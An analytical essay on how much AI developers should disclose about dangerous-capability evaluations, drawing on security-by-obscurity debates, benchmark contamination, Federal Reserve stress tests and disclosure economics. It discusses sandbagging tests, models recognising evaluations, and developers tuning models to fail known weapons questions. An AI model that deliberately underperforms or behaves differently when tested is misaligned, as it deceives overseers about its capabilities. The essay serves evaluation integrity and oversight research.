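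Biology's most useful case for AI testing is one in which scientists were too cautious. In 2013 a research group announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. The group withheld the toxin's genetic sequence because there was no treatment, but this also limited how many laboratories could look for one. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins, an error that secrecy had kept them from finding sooner. A developer that keeps all its test questions private runs the same risk, because nobody outside can find out if the questions are badly written.

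Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and that this would happen more often than in computer security. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which people can't patch the way they patch software. For example, criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people cannot easily stop trusting familiar voices.

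This conclusion doesn't fully apply to test reports. Shevlane and Dafoe mainly considered the publication of models and research, and their leading example was the text generator GPT-2. A test report usually helps an attacker much less than a model's code or weights would. Shevlane and Dafoe also deliberately left out the benefits of openness unrelated to security, including the ability to hold laboratories to account.

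### The objection to relying on secrecy

Computer security researchers have long distrusted secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a writer on military ciphers, argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. An army can change a key overnight, much faster than it can replace a whole system. This idea, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is the basis for publishing encryption methods and letting strangers try to break them.

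Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity,"* apply this tradition to AI. They accept that hiding the design of a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy because it creates false confidence and leaves the flaw for someone else to find. They also think published attacks change behavior in a way that general warnings do not. For example, critics had long doubted that removing names from a data set would protect the people in it, but organizations took the problem seriously only after researchers identified individuals in data that companies had released.

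*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) also makes a mathematical argument for openness. It models a contest between good hackers, who report flaws, and bad hackers, who exploit them. Each hacker chooses a system to examine. If several choose the same one, hacker i finds a flaw first with probability p_i = w(s_i) / Σ_j w(s_j), where s is skill and w is a weight that increases with it. The two kinds of hacker are equally skilled on average, but bad hackers stand to gain more because selling or exploiting a flaw generally pays far better than reporting it.

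Hiding how a system works makes it more expensive to examine, which can deter good hackers without deterring bad ones. Suppose finding a flaw is worth 10 to a good hacker and 100 to a bad one, and examining the hidden system costs 20. The good hacker would lose money even with no competition. The bad hacker, facing one equally skilled rival, has an even chance of winning 100 and so expects to gain 30 after costs.

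Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a good hacker is more likely to be the first to find the flaw in an open system than in a closed one, and a bad hacker is less likely to be. This holds whenever no hacker could do better by changing only their own choice. The number of hackers need not be very large. If an average of five hackers examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below 1%.

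The proof assumes that good hackers can get a flaw fixed, which is often true of software but mostly false of pathogens. It also assumes that at least some good hackers can examine open systems at no cost. Because the proof is about making systems easier to examine, it doesn't support publishing a working attack before there is a fix.

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, takes the objection further and applies it to biology. Two laboratories had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it might spread between mammals, and an American advisory board recommended against publishing their papers, though *Science* and *Nature* eventually did. In *On Securing Potentially Dangerous Virology Research*, Schneier argues that deleting technical details from such papers will not work, partly because computers cannot store the data securely enough. He does not claim to know how dangerous the research was.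 A developer's private file of weapons questions may leak too, but it can still be worth keeping secret, even if only for five years.

### A safeguard has no key to change

Kerckhoffs could recommend publishing almost everything about a cipher because one small secret, the key, kept the message safe. A language model has no obvious equivalent of the key.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give two conditions for a secret that a machine learning defence can acceptably rely on. The defender must be able to replace it easily, and an attacker must be unable to extract it by querying the system. Otherwise, they recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. They were writing about inputs designed to make a system, such as an image recognition system, go wrong, but the conditions are also useful for judging a chatbot's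 safeguards.

The safeguards on AI models seem to have no equivalent of a cryptographic key, which can be kept secret and easily replaced while the rest of the system is public. A developer can change the threshold at which a filter blocks a request, but users may learn roughly where it is by trying different requests. The deeper weakness is in what the filter and the model have learned. To change that, the developer has to retrain them, and retraining may not remove the weakness.

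This is a good reply to anyone who wants developers to publish their safeguards in full, but it is a weaker argument for trusting secrecy, because an attacker who can find a weakness by experiment does not need the report. Secrecy mainly delays attackers, and the value of the delay depends on whether the developer uses it to improve the safeguard. Some developers do. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares safeguards using a standard from the research organisation FAR.AI, attributes the most robust ones it tested to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement.

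Safeguards therefore fall somewhere between software and biology in how easily a weakness can be fixed. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can install a better filter for every user at once, even if building it takes months. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall the copies, and a weakness in them may last as long as anyone uses them.

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes a compromise it calls "open design and closed exploit details". Developers would publish their evaluation methods and general hazards, but share red-team prompts and filter thresholds only through trusted channels. The two can't always be separated clearly. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that naming particular safeguards, or describing how a developer tests them under pressure, could expose weaknesses. The same information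 also lets outsiders check that the safeguards work.

### Applying the argument to five pieces of information

Reporting that a model got 83% on a virology test doesn't teach anyone virology, but it might help an attacker choose which model to use. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators not to draw undue attention to a model that is both good at producing harmful information and poorly protected, but it accepts naming models that are already public. Attackers can compare public models by trying them, so the risk of misuse is usually too weak a reason to hide a released model's score, or the score that would have caused concern.

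The argument that publishing helps an attacker is even weaker for a test's question format, which includes the number of questions, how testers mark them, and whether the model must pick one answer or several. These details don't help anyone in a laboratory, but they can matter a great deal to an honest reader. For example, the choice of format made OpenAI's o1 and o3 look equally good at virology.

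The danger of publishing a real test item depends on the item. A question from a textbook wouldn't help an attacker, but a question about why a critical step in making a weapon keeps failing, printed with its answer, could provide the information that is hardest to get. Deleting the answer helps only partly, since the question still shows which step experts consider difficult. In cybersecurity, a practice network built from old flaws is much less dangerous to publish than a test that uses a flaw nobody has fixed. These differences justify withholding particular items, and perhaps whole sets of weapons questions, but not invented examples that resemble them.

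**A full threat model** can save an attacker the work of choosing the most promising route, putting the steps in order and finding the points where a model would help, even if every fact in it is public. A general description, such as a novice who wants to make a known biological agent, reveals almost nothing. Bostrom observes that the better defenders become at identifying their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. In biology, where defences may take years, all four premises can easily be true. They are less likely to be true of a threat model that reconstructs past cyberattacks, like the one Google DeepMind described for Gemini 3 Pro, because attackers already know that those methods worked.

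The case for secrecy is strongest when a safeguard weakness has not been patched, though it applies only to the working details and usually only for a while. A reliable way around a safeguard may require no expertise to use, and the people who most need to know about it are the few who can fix it. ISED warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give the public a step-by-step guide to attacking the model. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends telling developers what kind of failure occurred and which protection it affected, but keeping the exact attack materials for authorised reviewers. Withholding those materials also stops a developer from blocking only the examples it has seen. The *AI Security Leaderboard* similarly publishes its overall results and lets governments, AI developers and established security researchers request the full version.

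Once a developer has fixed the weakness, the main reason to withhold the method no longer applies, unless the same attack still works on other companies' models. Even before then, the developer can tell the public that the weakness exists and how serious it is. In its account of the attack on GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, for example, OpenAI reported how badly the safeguards had failed but not how the attack worked.

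## Does a test stop working once it is public?

Publishing a test question may spoil the test, so a developer can have a good reason to withhold the question even if it would be no use to an attacker. The question may leak into models' training data, or a developer may tune its model to the test. A model may also recognise a test described in its training data and behave differently. The evidence for leaks is much stronger than the evidence for the other two problems.

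### Leaks

The clearest recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects, each with a fix that a human programmer had already published. OpenAI created the set in 2024 and has since stopped reporting scores on it, for reasons given in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each problem over 15 turns, to draw out anything they had memorized. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash output details of the problem and the line numbers of the fix.

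GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden checks required a setting that the task description did not specify, and GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added about 6 percentage points to the score, as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months.

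OpenAI notes that a model may also find answers by browsing during a test, so published answers can spoil the test even for a model trained before they appeared.

Contamination makes the developer look good on a programming test, but on a weapons test it makes the model look more dangerous, which few developers want. This errs on the side of caution, though it could still lead a company to restrict a harmless model. A low score on a published weapons test remains useful evidence, provided the model performed as well as it could, because any leaks would have raised the score.

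### Tuning

A developer tunes to a test when it raises the model's score without an equal improvement in the underlying ability, which it can do without copying any questions. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that training on a test's format alone may raise the score. Evaluators can also tune by accident if they keep adjusting their prompts until the model does well. The guide suggests using 70–80% of the questions for these adjustments and saving the rest for the final score.

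Deliberate tuning is hard to prove from scores. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, another programming test, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Tuning might explain some of that rise, but the models also became much better at programming, and OpenAI does not attribute any of the rise to tuning.

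On a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer would be tempted to tune its model toward a lower score. It could train the model to refuse or fail the questions it knows about, while leaving it just as capable on new ones. Outside evaluators therefore have a good reason to hide their questions from developers. The same risk is a poor reason for a developer to hide its own questions from the public, since it has already seen them, although publishing them would let other developers tune to them.

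### Recognition

A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for this in a situation where high scores might block the model's release or lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 showed clear signs of suspecting a test in 52% of these samples and 0% of the comparison cases. It still got at least 99.6% of the answers right.

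The contrast between 52% and zero suggests that GPT-5.5 recognized Apollo's test from something in the situation itself. If so, hiding the method from the public would not have helped. The figures don't show that the model had read about the test. Publishing the exact wording could still make the test easier for later models to recognize, so an evaluator has some reason to withhold it. The evaluator can safely disclose that it ran such a test and how often the model seemed suspicious.

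### How evaluators protect their questions

SecureBio, which wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, has published its rules for protecting its evaluations. It keeps some tasks private within the organisation and regularly compares models' scores on these held-out tasks with their scores on the rest. A model that has memorised the shared tasks should do worse on the held-out ones.

SecureBio also adds canary strings to its evaluations, which are unique sequences of characters that an author puts in every copy of a test. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included the test. This protection fails if a developer doesn't run the search, or if somebody retypes a question on a forum without the string, so SecureBio also checks whether its tasks have appeared in public.

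When SecureBio runs a private test for a developer, it reports only overall scores and withholds the solutions and scoring information. A developer that learned its model had failed questions 12, 31 and 40 could work on those three topics, but it could do much less with an overall score of 62%. The drawback is that nobody outside SecureBio can see which skills the model lacked. SecureBio also forbids companies to train on any part of its evaluations.

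Evaluators can also replace old questions with new ones, much as OpenAI used recent browser flaws to test GPT-6.2. The new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so to measure progress, evaluators have to test an older model on them too.

### What an 18-point gap means

Suppose a model scores 78% on 150 shared questions and 60% on 50 held-out ones. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance with different questions, is:

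√(0.78 × 0.22 / 150 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 50) ≈ 0.077, or 7.7 points

The 18-point gap is therefore about 2.3 standard errors. If the two sets were equally hard and the model had seen neither, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. This suggests contamination or tuning, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 33 points.

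The gap may also have causes other than leaks. The held-out questions may simply be harder, especially if the evaluator wrote them later or did not choose them at random. To check, the evaluator could test an older model that cannot have seen either set. If that model also does 18 points worse on the held-out questions, leaks probably did not cause the gap. The safeguards may also have blocked more of the held-out questions, which the evaluator can check by counting refusals.

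Chance is a more plausible explanation for the gap if the evaluator has tested many models. Among ten uncontaminated models, the probability that at least one would show a gap this large is about 18%. The standard error may also be too small if many questions concern the same few laboratory procedures, because a model that misunderstands one procedure will get several questions wrong at once.

Fifty held-out questions are too few to reliably detect a moderate leak. If leaks had raised the shared score from 60% to 70%, a comparison of this size would miss the difference about three times in four, using the usual cut-off of about two standard errors. On a weapons test, a higher score on the held-out questions would be more worrying. If the model scored 60% on the shared questions and 78% on the held-out ones, the developer might have trained it to fail the shared questions.

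An evaluator could publish both scores, the size of each set and how it chose the held-out questions without revealing a single question.

### Publishing the questions and publishing the method

Keeping a test secret can hide badly written questions, as it hid the errors about the botulinum toxin. Audits of public tests have found many such questions. When OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model often failed, it found serious faults in 59.4% of them, including checks that rejected correct solutions. These faults remained even though three experts had independently reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set.

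OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later audited that test too, estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI could audit another organisation's test because the tasks were public.

Most details of a method can be public without spoiling the test. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report what claim they are testing, what skills the tasks cover, which tools and safeguards were active, how large the budget was and how they checked for contamination. A model doesn't become better at virology by reading that a test had 100 questions and a budget of 5 million tokens. Publishing a detailed marking guide could spoil the test, because a developer could train a model to include exactly the points that earn marks.

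### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

Bank stress tests are a better argument for keeping part of a method secret. Since 2009 the US Federal Reserve has tested large banks by estimating how much they would lose in a hypothetical recession. Since 2020 the results have helped determine how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses, so a bank can save money by looking safer than it is.

For years the Federal Reserve published the recession scenario and each bank's stress-test results but kept much of the calculation behind those results secret. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) explains that the Fed gave only a broad description of its models until 2018. In 2019 the Fed began to release more about some equations and key variables, and to show how the models worked on imaginary loan portfolios.

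Some banks tuned to the test anyway in the late 2010s by buying short-term financial protection that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr describes how this reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. The protection was cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, but the banks could not have afforded to keep renewing it in a real one. Barr uses this case to argue against publishing the models. It also shows the limits of secrecy, because the models were still partly secret at the time.

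Bank trade groups sued in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve changed course and proposed to publish its stress test models in full. It would disclose the models' equations, variables, coefficients and limitations, and the reasons for its modeling choices (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*). The board approved the final rules 6 to 1 on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

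The board will now ask for public comment every year on the scenarios and on any major change to the models. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* adds that banks with large trading businesses will face two imaginary market shocks a year, and the larger loss will count. This should make it harder for a bank to prepare for one particular shock.

Barr voted against the final rules, having set out his objections earlier in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025). He expects banks to buy more of whatever the models wrongly treat as safe, and if many banks buy the same assets, the whole system becomes more fragile. He also thinks the annual comment process will slow improvements to the models, and that banks will complain only about models that are too strict. The Federal Reserve cannot make the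 models secret again if publishing them turns out to be a mistake.

In February 2026 the board left banks' capital requirements unchanged until 2027 so that it could first use public comments to correct the models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, called this an example of the stagnation he had predicted.

Supporters of publication think secrecy has protected bad models. Stephen Miran, another governor, argued that the test had never faced the scrutiny of public comment, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency* reports that the trade groups blamed flawed models for unnecessary swings in capital requirements and more expensive credit. Aiken and colleagues expect academics and financial analysts to help improve the models, and banks to plan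 better once they understand the rules. They concede that banks may come to rely on the same models and that risks may build up while changes are delayed.

Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse mathematically whether a regulator should publish the models it uses to stress-test banks. Publishing them encourages banks to game the test, but secrecy can make banks avoid useful investments for fear of failing. The regulator can reduce that fear by making the test easier, yet publishing part of the model may still be best, for example when banks have a strong appetite for risk. In an article for Duke University, Leitner and Williams warn that partial disclosure may lead banks to crowd into investments resembling the published examples. An AI developer could likewise concentrate on a test's published sample questions.

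It is too early to say who is right about the banks, since the final rules set the models for the 2027 test. The comparison also gives AI developers only limited support for keeping their tests secret. The Federal Reserve hid its models from the companies it was testing, whereas a developer that runs its own tests is testing itself. The Federal Reserve also published every bank's results, even in the years when it disclosed less about its models.

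### What this lets a developer withhold

Concern about spoiling a test justifies withholding the questions, the answers, the detailed marking guides, the results for individual questions and the exact wording of situations designed to catch sandbagging. This applies only while the test is in use, so a developer that retires a set of questions should publish it unless the contents could help an attacker.

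The same concern does not justify withholding the number and format of the questions, the scores of human experts, the elicitation budget or the result that would have caused alarm. For example, Anthropic could have kept its 33 weapons questions private and still disclosed whether they tested recall or planning, because no model could have learned the answers from that.

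## How do commercial and legal incentives affect disclosure?

Companies also have business reasons to withhold information about their tests. They rarely cite these reasons for a particular omission, so most of the evidence is indirect, such as what they tell investors.

### Trade secrets

A company that learns how to get more out of a model can sell a better product, so it may not want rivals to copy its elicitation methods. In October 2026 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that outside evaluators' findings could reveal trade secrets, and that evaluators' staff might take what they learned to a competitor. Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its work with evaluators. Another person told Reuters that the material companies most want to protect can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

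The Frontier Model Forum gives commercial reasons for withholding some information. It would share "proprietary" custom benchmarks only within trusted networks, and it cites proprietary concerns as one reason to keep training data private. Many of the experts it consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation techniques, but there was no consensus, so the Forum recommended restricted sharing. It cited the risk of misuse and did not mention competition. Developers plausibly withhold these techniques for commercial reasons too, but that is an inference. The Forum does accept that developers could publish the number of hours spent on elicitation, or general principles such as giving the model tools.

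*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) uses "proprietary" for any information whose disclosure could change a firm's future earnings. This includes a clever prompt, because rivals could use it, and a bad safety score, because customers might leave. If a developer says only that it removed proprietary material, readers can't tell which kind it removed.

The trade-secret argument is reasonable for a prompt that took months to write or a set of test questions that was expensive to commission. It is much weaker for the number of attempts a model was allowed, and it hardly applies to the score that would have counted as alarming.

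### Reputation and lawsuits

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's warning that its models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, leading to "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". Anthropic also warns that an accident at another company could damage the whole industry's reputation. These warnings are about incidents, but a frightening test result could plausibly do similar damage. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists reputational damage from worrying behavior becoming public among the risks a company takes when it gives evaluators deeper access.

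The same filing shows that legal pressure can also make companies disclose more. Companies that sell shares must tell investors about the risks, and Anthropic used 93 of the filing's 335 pages to describe them. A general warning that a model could help someone build a weapon may protect the company if investors later complain, but it doesn't include the model's test results.

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models. A published test result might help a plaintiff prove that the company knew about a danger, which gives the company a reason to keep the result private. Investors could also sue if they lost money after relying on a safety claim that internal tests contradicted. That risk gives a company reason to make fewer and vaguer claims, but also not to hide results that investors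 would care about. These effects are inferred from how such lawsuits work.

Test results that a company keeps private can still come out in court. New Mexico sued Meta over the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms, and the computer scientist Damon McCoy testified for the state. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that he cited Meta's internal tests, in which its chatbots broke the company's content policies up to 67% of the time.

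New Mexico accused Meta of failing to disclose dangers to children, and Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026) put the possible penalties at over $2 billion. Meta's lawyer told the jury that the company had repeatedly warned users that harmful content gets past its safeguards. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial* (2026). A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should publish broad warnings but withhold its failure rates.

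Harsher penalties for silence don't always lead to more disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay damages for hiding an estimate of what an asset is worth. As the damages increase, the seller discloses less often. The likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset they know little about, which makes silence more profitable. This effect probably matters less for dangerous capabilities, because most victims of an attack using the model would not be the developer's customers.

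Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find that when companies fear being sued for hiding bad news, those with good news also have less need to publish it, because silence begins to look reassuring. Marinovic and Varas still conclude that stricter law can be an efficient way to get information out, especially when the information is proprietary.

### Time and competition

Safety testing and reporting take staff time just before a launch, when companies have little to spare. Charnock and colleagues note that longer outside evaluations need employees to oversee them and could interfere with the release schedule. Apollo and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has warned investors that AI progress could outpace its ability to evaluate new models. A company that lacks time to test its models will presumably also lack time to report the results.

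Lack of time is a good excuse for not running another uplift study but a poor one for leaving out a figure the developer already has. For example, if the developer decided in advance what score would change its conclusion, it can report that score in one sentence.

The clearest statement from a developer on how competition affects disclosure comes from Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, a California bill requiring large developers to publish safety information. Anthropic argued that, without such a law, competition could increasingly push companies to cut back their work on safety and disclosure. A company that publishes more than its rivals takes on extra work and gives critics more to quote, whereas a legal requirement applies to all of them.

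Anthropic also wanted the law to require more detail about tests, and wrote that documenting its red-teaming strengthens its work. That is hard to reconcile with its decision not to publish the results that would have put Mythos 5.2 over its CB-2 threshold. Anthropic may have a good reason for withholding them, but it did not need a law's permission to publish them.

### When silence looks like bad news

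In theory, commercial and legal motives for withholding results might not matter much, because readers could assume the worst about any company that keeps quiet. Economists have studied this argument since at least 1981. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, may not lie, and can prove any claim at no cost. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty.

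The argument also works for safety scores. Suppose that every firm has tested its model, that scores run from 0 (dangerous) to 1 (safe), and that all scores are equally likely. If nobody publishes, readers assume an average score of 0.5, so every firm above 0.5 gains by publishing. The remaining firms average 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too. This continues until every firm with a score above zero has published. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) similarly concluded that buyers expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavorable.

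Dye's 1985 paper showed how the argument fails. If outsiders can't tell whether a firm has tested its model, a firm with a bad result can withhold it and appear not to have tested. Smith sets out the mathematics briefly in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

Let p be the share of firms that have not tested, and suppose that tested firms stay silent if they score below some cut-off T. Readers who see no result could be looking at either kind of firm. The untested firms are a share p of the total, and their models would score 1/2 on average. The tested firms that stay silent are a share (1 − p)T, and they average T/2. The average for all silent firms is therefore:

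[p × 1/2 + (1 − p)T × T/2] / [p + (1 − p)T]

A firm that scores exactly T must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so T equals this average. Multiplying out gives (1 − p)T² + 2pT − p = 0, and the positive solution is:

T = √p / (1 + √p)

The cut-off is about 0.41 if half of firms have tested (p = 0.5) and about 0.31 if 80% have (p = 0.2).

| Firms that have tested | Cut-off for publishing | All firms that stay silent | Silent firms that are hiding a score |
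|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 80% | 0.31 | 45% | 55% |
| 95% | 0.18 | 22% | 78% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

The cut-off falls slowly as more firms test. Even when 95% of firms have tested, almost a fifth of those withhold their results. Silence helps the worst firms most. When half of firms have tested, readers treat a silent firm that scored 0.05 as if it had scored 0.41. This hurts honest firms that have not tested, because readers also rate them at 0.41, although their models would average 0.5 if tested.

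### How well the model fits AI developers

The cut-offs depend on assumptions that are only partly true of AI companies:

- **Firms care only about how readers rate them now.** Smith points out that managers often publish bad news, perhaps to build a reputation for candor or to avoid lawsuits. OpenAI did so when it reported that early versions of GPT-6.2 resisted jailbreaks less well than the previous model.
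- **Publishing is free.** If it costs a firm the equivalent of c on its score, for example by revealing a trade secret, some firms will stay silent even when everybody has tested. The cut-off then satisfies T − c = T/2, so T = 2c. A cost of 0.1 silences every firm below 0.2.
- **Everyone agrees on what a good score is.** A high cyber score might attract customers and also alarm a regulator. Smith describes a related model in which good news can provoke someone to act against the firm, and the firm may then publish only middling results.
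- **Readers know how many firms have tested and reason correctly.** Few readers of a model report do this calculation, and a company can exploit that.
- **A firm that has not tested cannot prove it, and chance decides which firms have tested.** The first half is realistic, since it is hard to prove that a test never took place. The second half is not, because companies choose what to test.

The leading developers have promised to test for biological and cyber risks, so nobody doubts that they have some results. By Grossman's argument, they should therefore feel pressure to publish a headline score. They should feel much less pressure to publish the details, because outsiders don't know whether a company also ran a harder version of a virology test, or repeated a test with better elicitation and got a more worrying result. For most Chinese releases, outsiders can't tell whether the developer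 ran a test at all.

Developers could publish a list of every dangerous capability evaluation they ran, including those whose results they withhold, so that readers could tell when a company had chosen not to publish a result. A broad description of each test would be enough and would not reveal any questions.

Meta's Llama 4 is a partial counterexample. Under Grossman's theory, buyers would have assumed the worst when Meta withheld all its biological and cyber test results. But anyone could download Llama 4 and test it, so withholding them concealed less than it would have for a model that outsiders could access only through Meta.

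### Does forced disclosure discourage testing?

If a company must publish whatever its tests find, it may prefer not to test. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are, and finds that fewer will pay if the law forces them to disclose what they learn.

The safety scores above show why. Suppose a firm's profit equals the rating that readers give it. Under forced disclosure, an untested firm gets 0.5 and a tested firm gets its own score, which also averages 0.5, so testing doesn't raise its expected profit. Now suppose firms may stay silent and half of them have tested. An untested firm gets 0.41. A tested firm gets its own score or 0.41, whichever is higher, which averages 0.59. Testing now raises the firm's expected profit by about 0.17, partly because the firm can hide a bad result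 and partly because readers are suspicious of firms that publish nothing. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, testing still has some value under forced disclosure, because a firm that knows the risk can set a better price, but less than under voluntary disclosure.

The paper concludes that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Under voluntary disclosure, companies withhold bad news, but they also test more and so publish more good news. The paper finds no simple condition for when one rule is better than the other.

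Other work is also divided on whether disclosure should be mandatory. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that sellers who can stay silent have too much incentive to investigate, and that requiring them to disclose is desirable, though buyers might need the freedom to stay silent. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that voluntary disclosure can be better when owners know something about an asset before they investigate it. AI developers are in that position because they have watched the model throughout its training.

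Polinsky and Shavell's model assumes that customers suffer the harm, so they buy less of a product they believe to be risky. That assumption fits dangerous capabilities poorly, because someone who uses a chatbot to write emails has little reason to cancel if the model might help a stranger make a weapon. Any pressure on the developer would have to come mainly from governments and the public, and a company might avoid a test because it feared their reaction. But developers also need test results to decide which safeguards to build, and they have promised in their safety frameworks to run the tests.

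A government could answer the objection by requiring the testing as well. Polinsky and Shavell accept that forced disclosure would be the better rule if regulators could perfectly control what firms investigate, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. For example, American rules required bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider. The rules did not require tests with a heavier rider or tests of how long the brake cables last. Mattress manufacturers had to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was poisonous.

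A rule for AI could fail in the same way. A law that required "a virology benchmark" would have accepted the single-answer format that made OpenAI's o1 and o3 look equal. That risk is a reason to write the rule carefully and update it often, but it hardly justifies letting companies withhold the results of tests they have already run.

Polinsky and Shavell also show that the choice of disclosure rule doesn't matter if firms must pay for all the harm their products cause, whether or not they were careful. Customers then expect full compensation, so they don't need to know the risk, and the firm raises its price to cover the compensation. No AI company could pay for the harm from a pandemic, so this solution works better for smaller harms.

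### A check from everyday harms

Mental health is a good test of these explanations because it involves no weapons. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some users in more than one group.

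OpenAI published the percentages of ChatGPT users who showed signs of mental health crises, but not the numbers of people. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) estimated those numbers from the company's figure of more than 800 million weekly users. It found that about 1.2 million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning and about 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania. The headline illustrates how disclosure can hurt a company's reputation. It named OpenAI, which had measured the problem, though competitors presumably have the same problem.

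The estimates depend on OpenAI's own definitions and its system for detecting these conversations. The company warned that they could change substantially as its methods improve. It also said that catching a useful share of real cases means accepting some false alarms, but it did not publish how often the system raises false alarms or misses real cases.

Those error rates could greatly change what OpenAI's figure means. Suppose that 0.05% of users are at risk, and that the system catches 80% of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. It would then flag 0.14% of all users, close to OpenAI's figure, and about 71% of those flags would be false. The figure could also be too low, since a count of explicit signs may miss people who only hint at their plans. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that the classifier it uses to block content sometimes underestimates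 how serious a message is.

OpenAI was more open about some of its tests. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 91% of the time, up from 77%. The company disclosed that the clinicians who rated the answers agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the new mental health tests deliberately use cases that earlier models handled badly, so their error rates do not apply to ordinary use.

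For ordinary use, OpenAI reported only that unsatisfactory answers in suicide and self-harm conversations had fallen by an estimated 65%, without giving the starting rate. A drop from 20% to 7% and one from 2% to 0.7% are both 65% reductions, but with over a million people affected each week, the first would leave far more of them with a bad answer.

OpenAI should not publish real conversations, because they are private. Releasing the test conversations could let models train on them, and publishing a working way around the suicide safeguards could get someone killed. These reasons don't apply to the starting rate or the classifier's error rates. Trade secrecy is also a weak explanation for withholding those figures, because a failure rate doesn't reveal how to build a classifier, and OpenAI must have had some estimate of the starting rate to calculate the fall. The remaining reasons are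 doubt about the quality of the numbers, which OpenAI has acknowledged, and fear of headlines and lawsuits, which is inferred.

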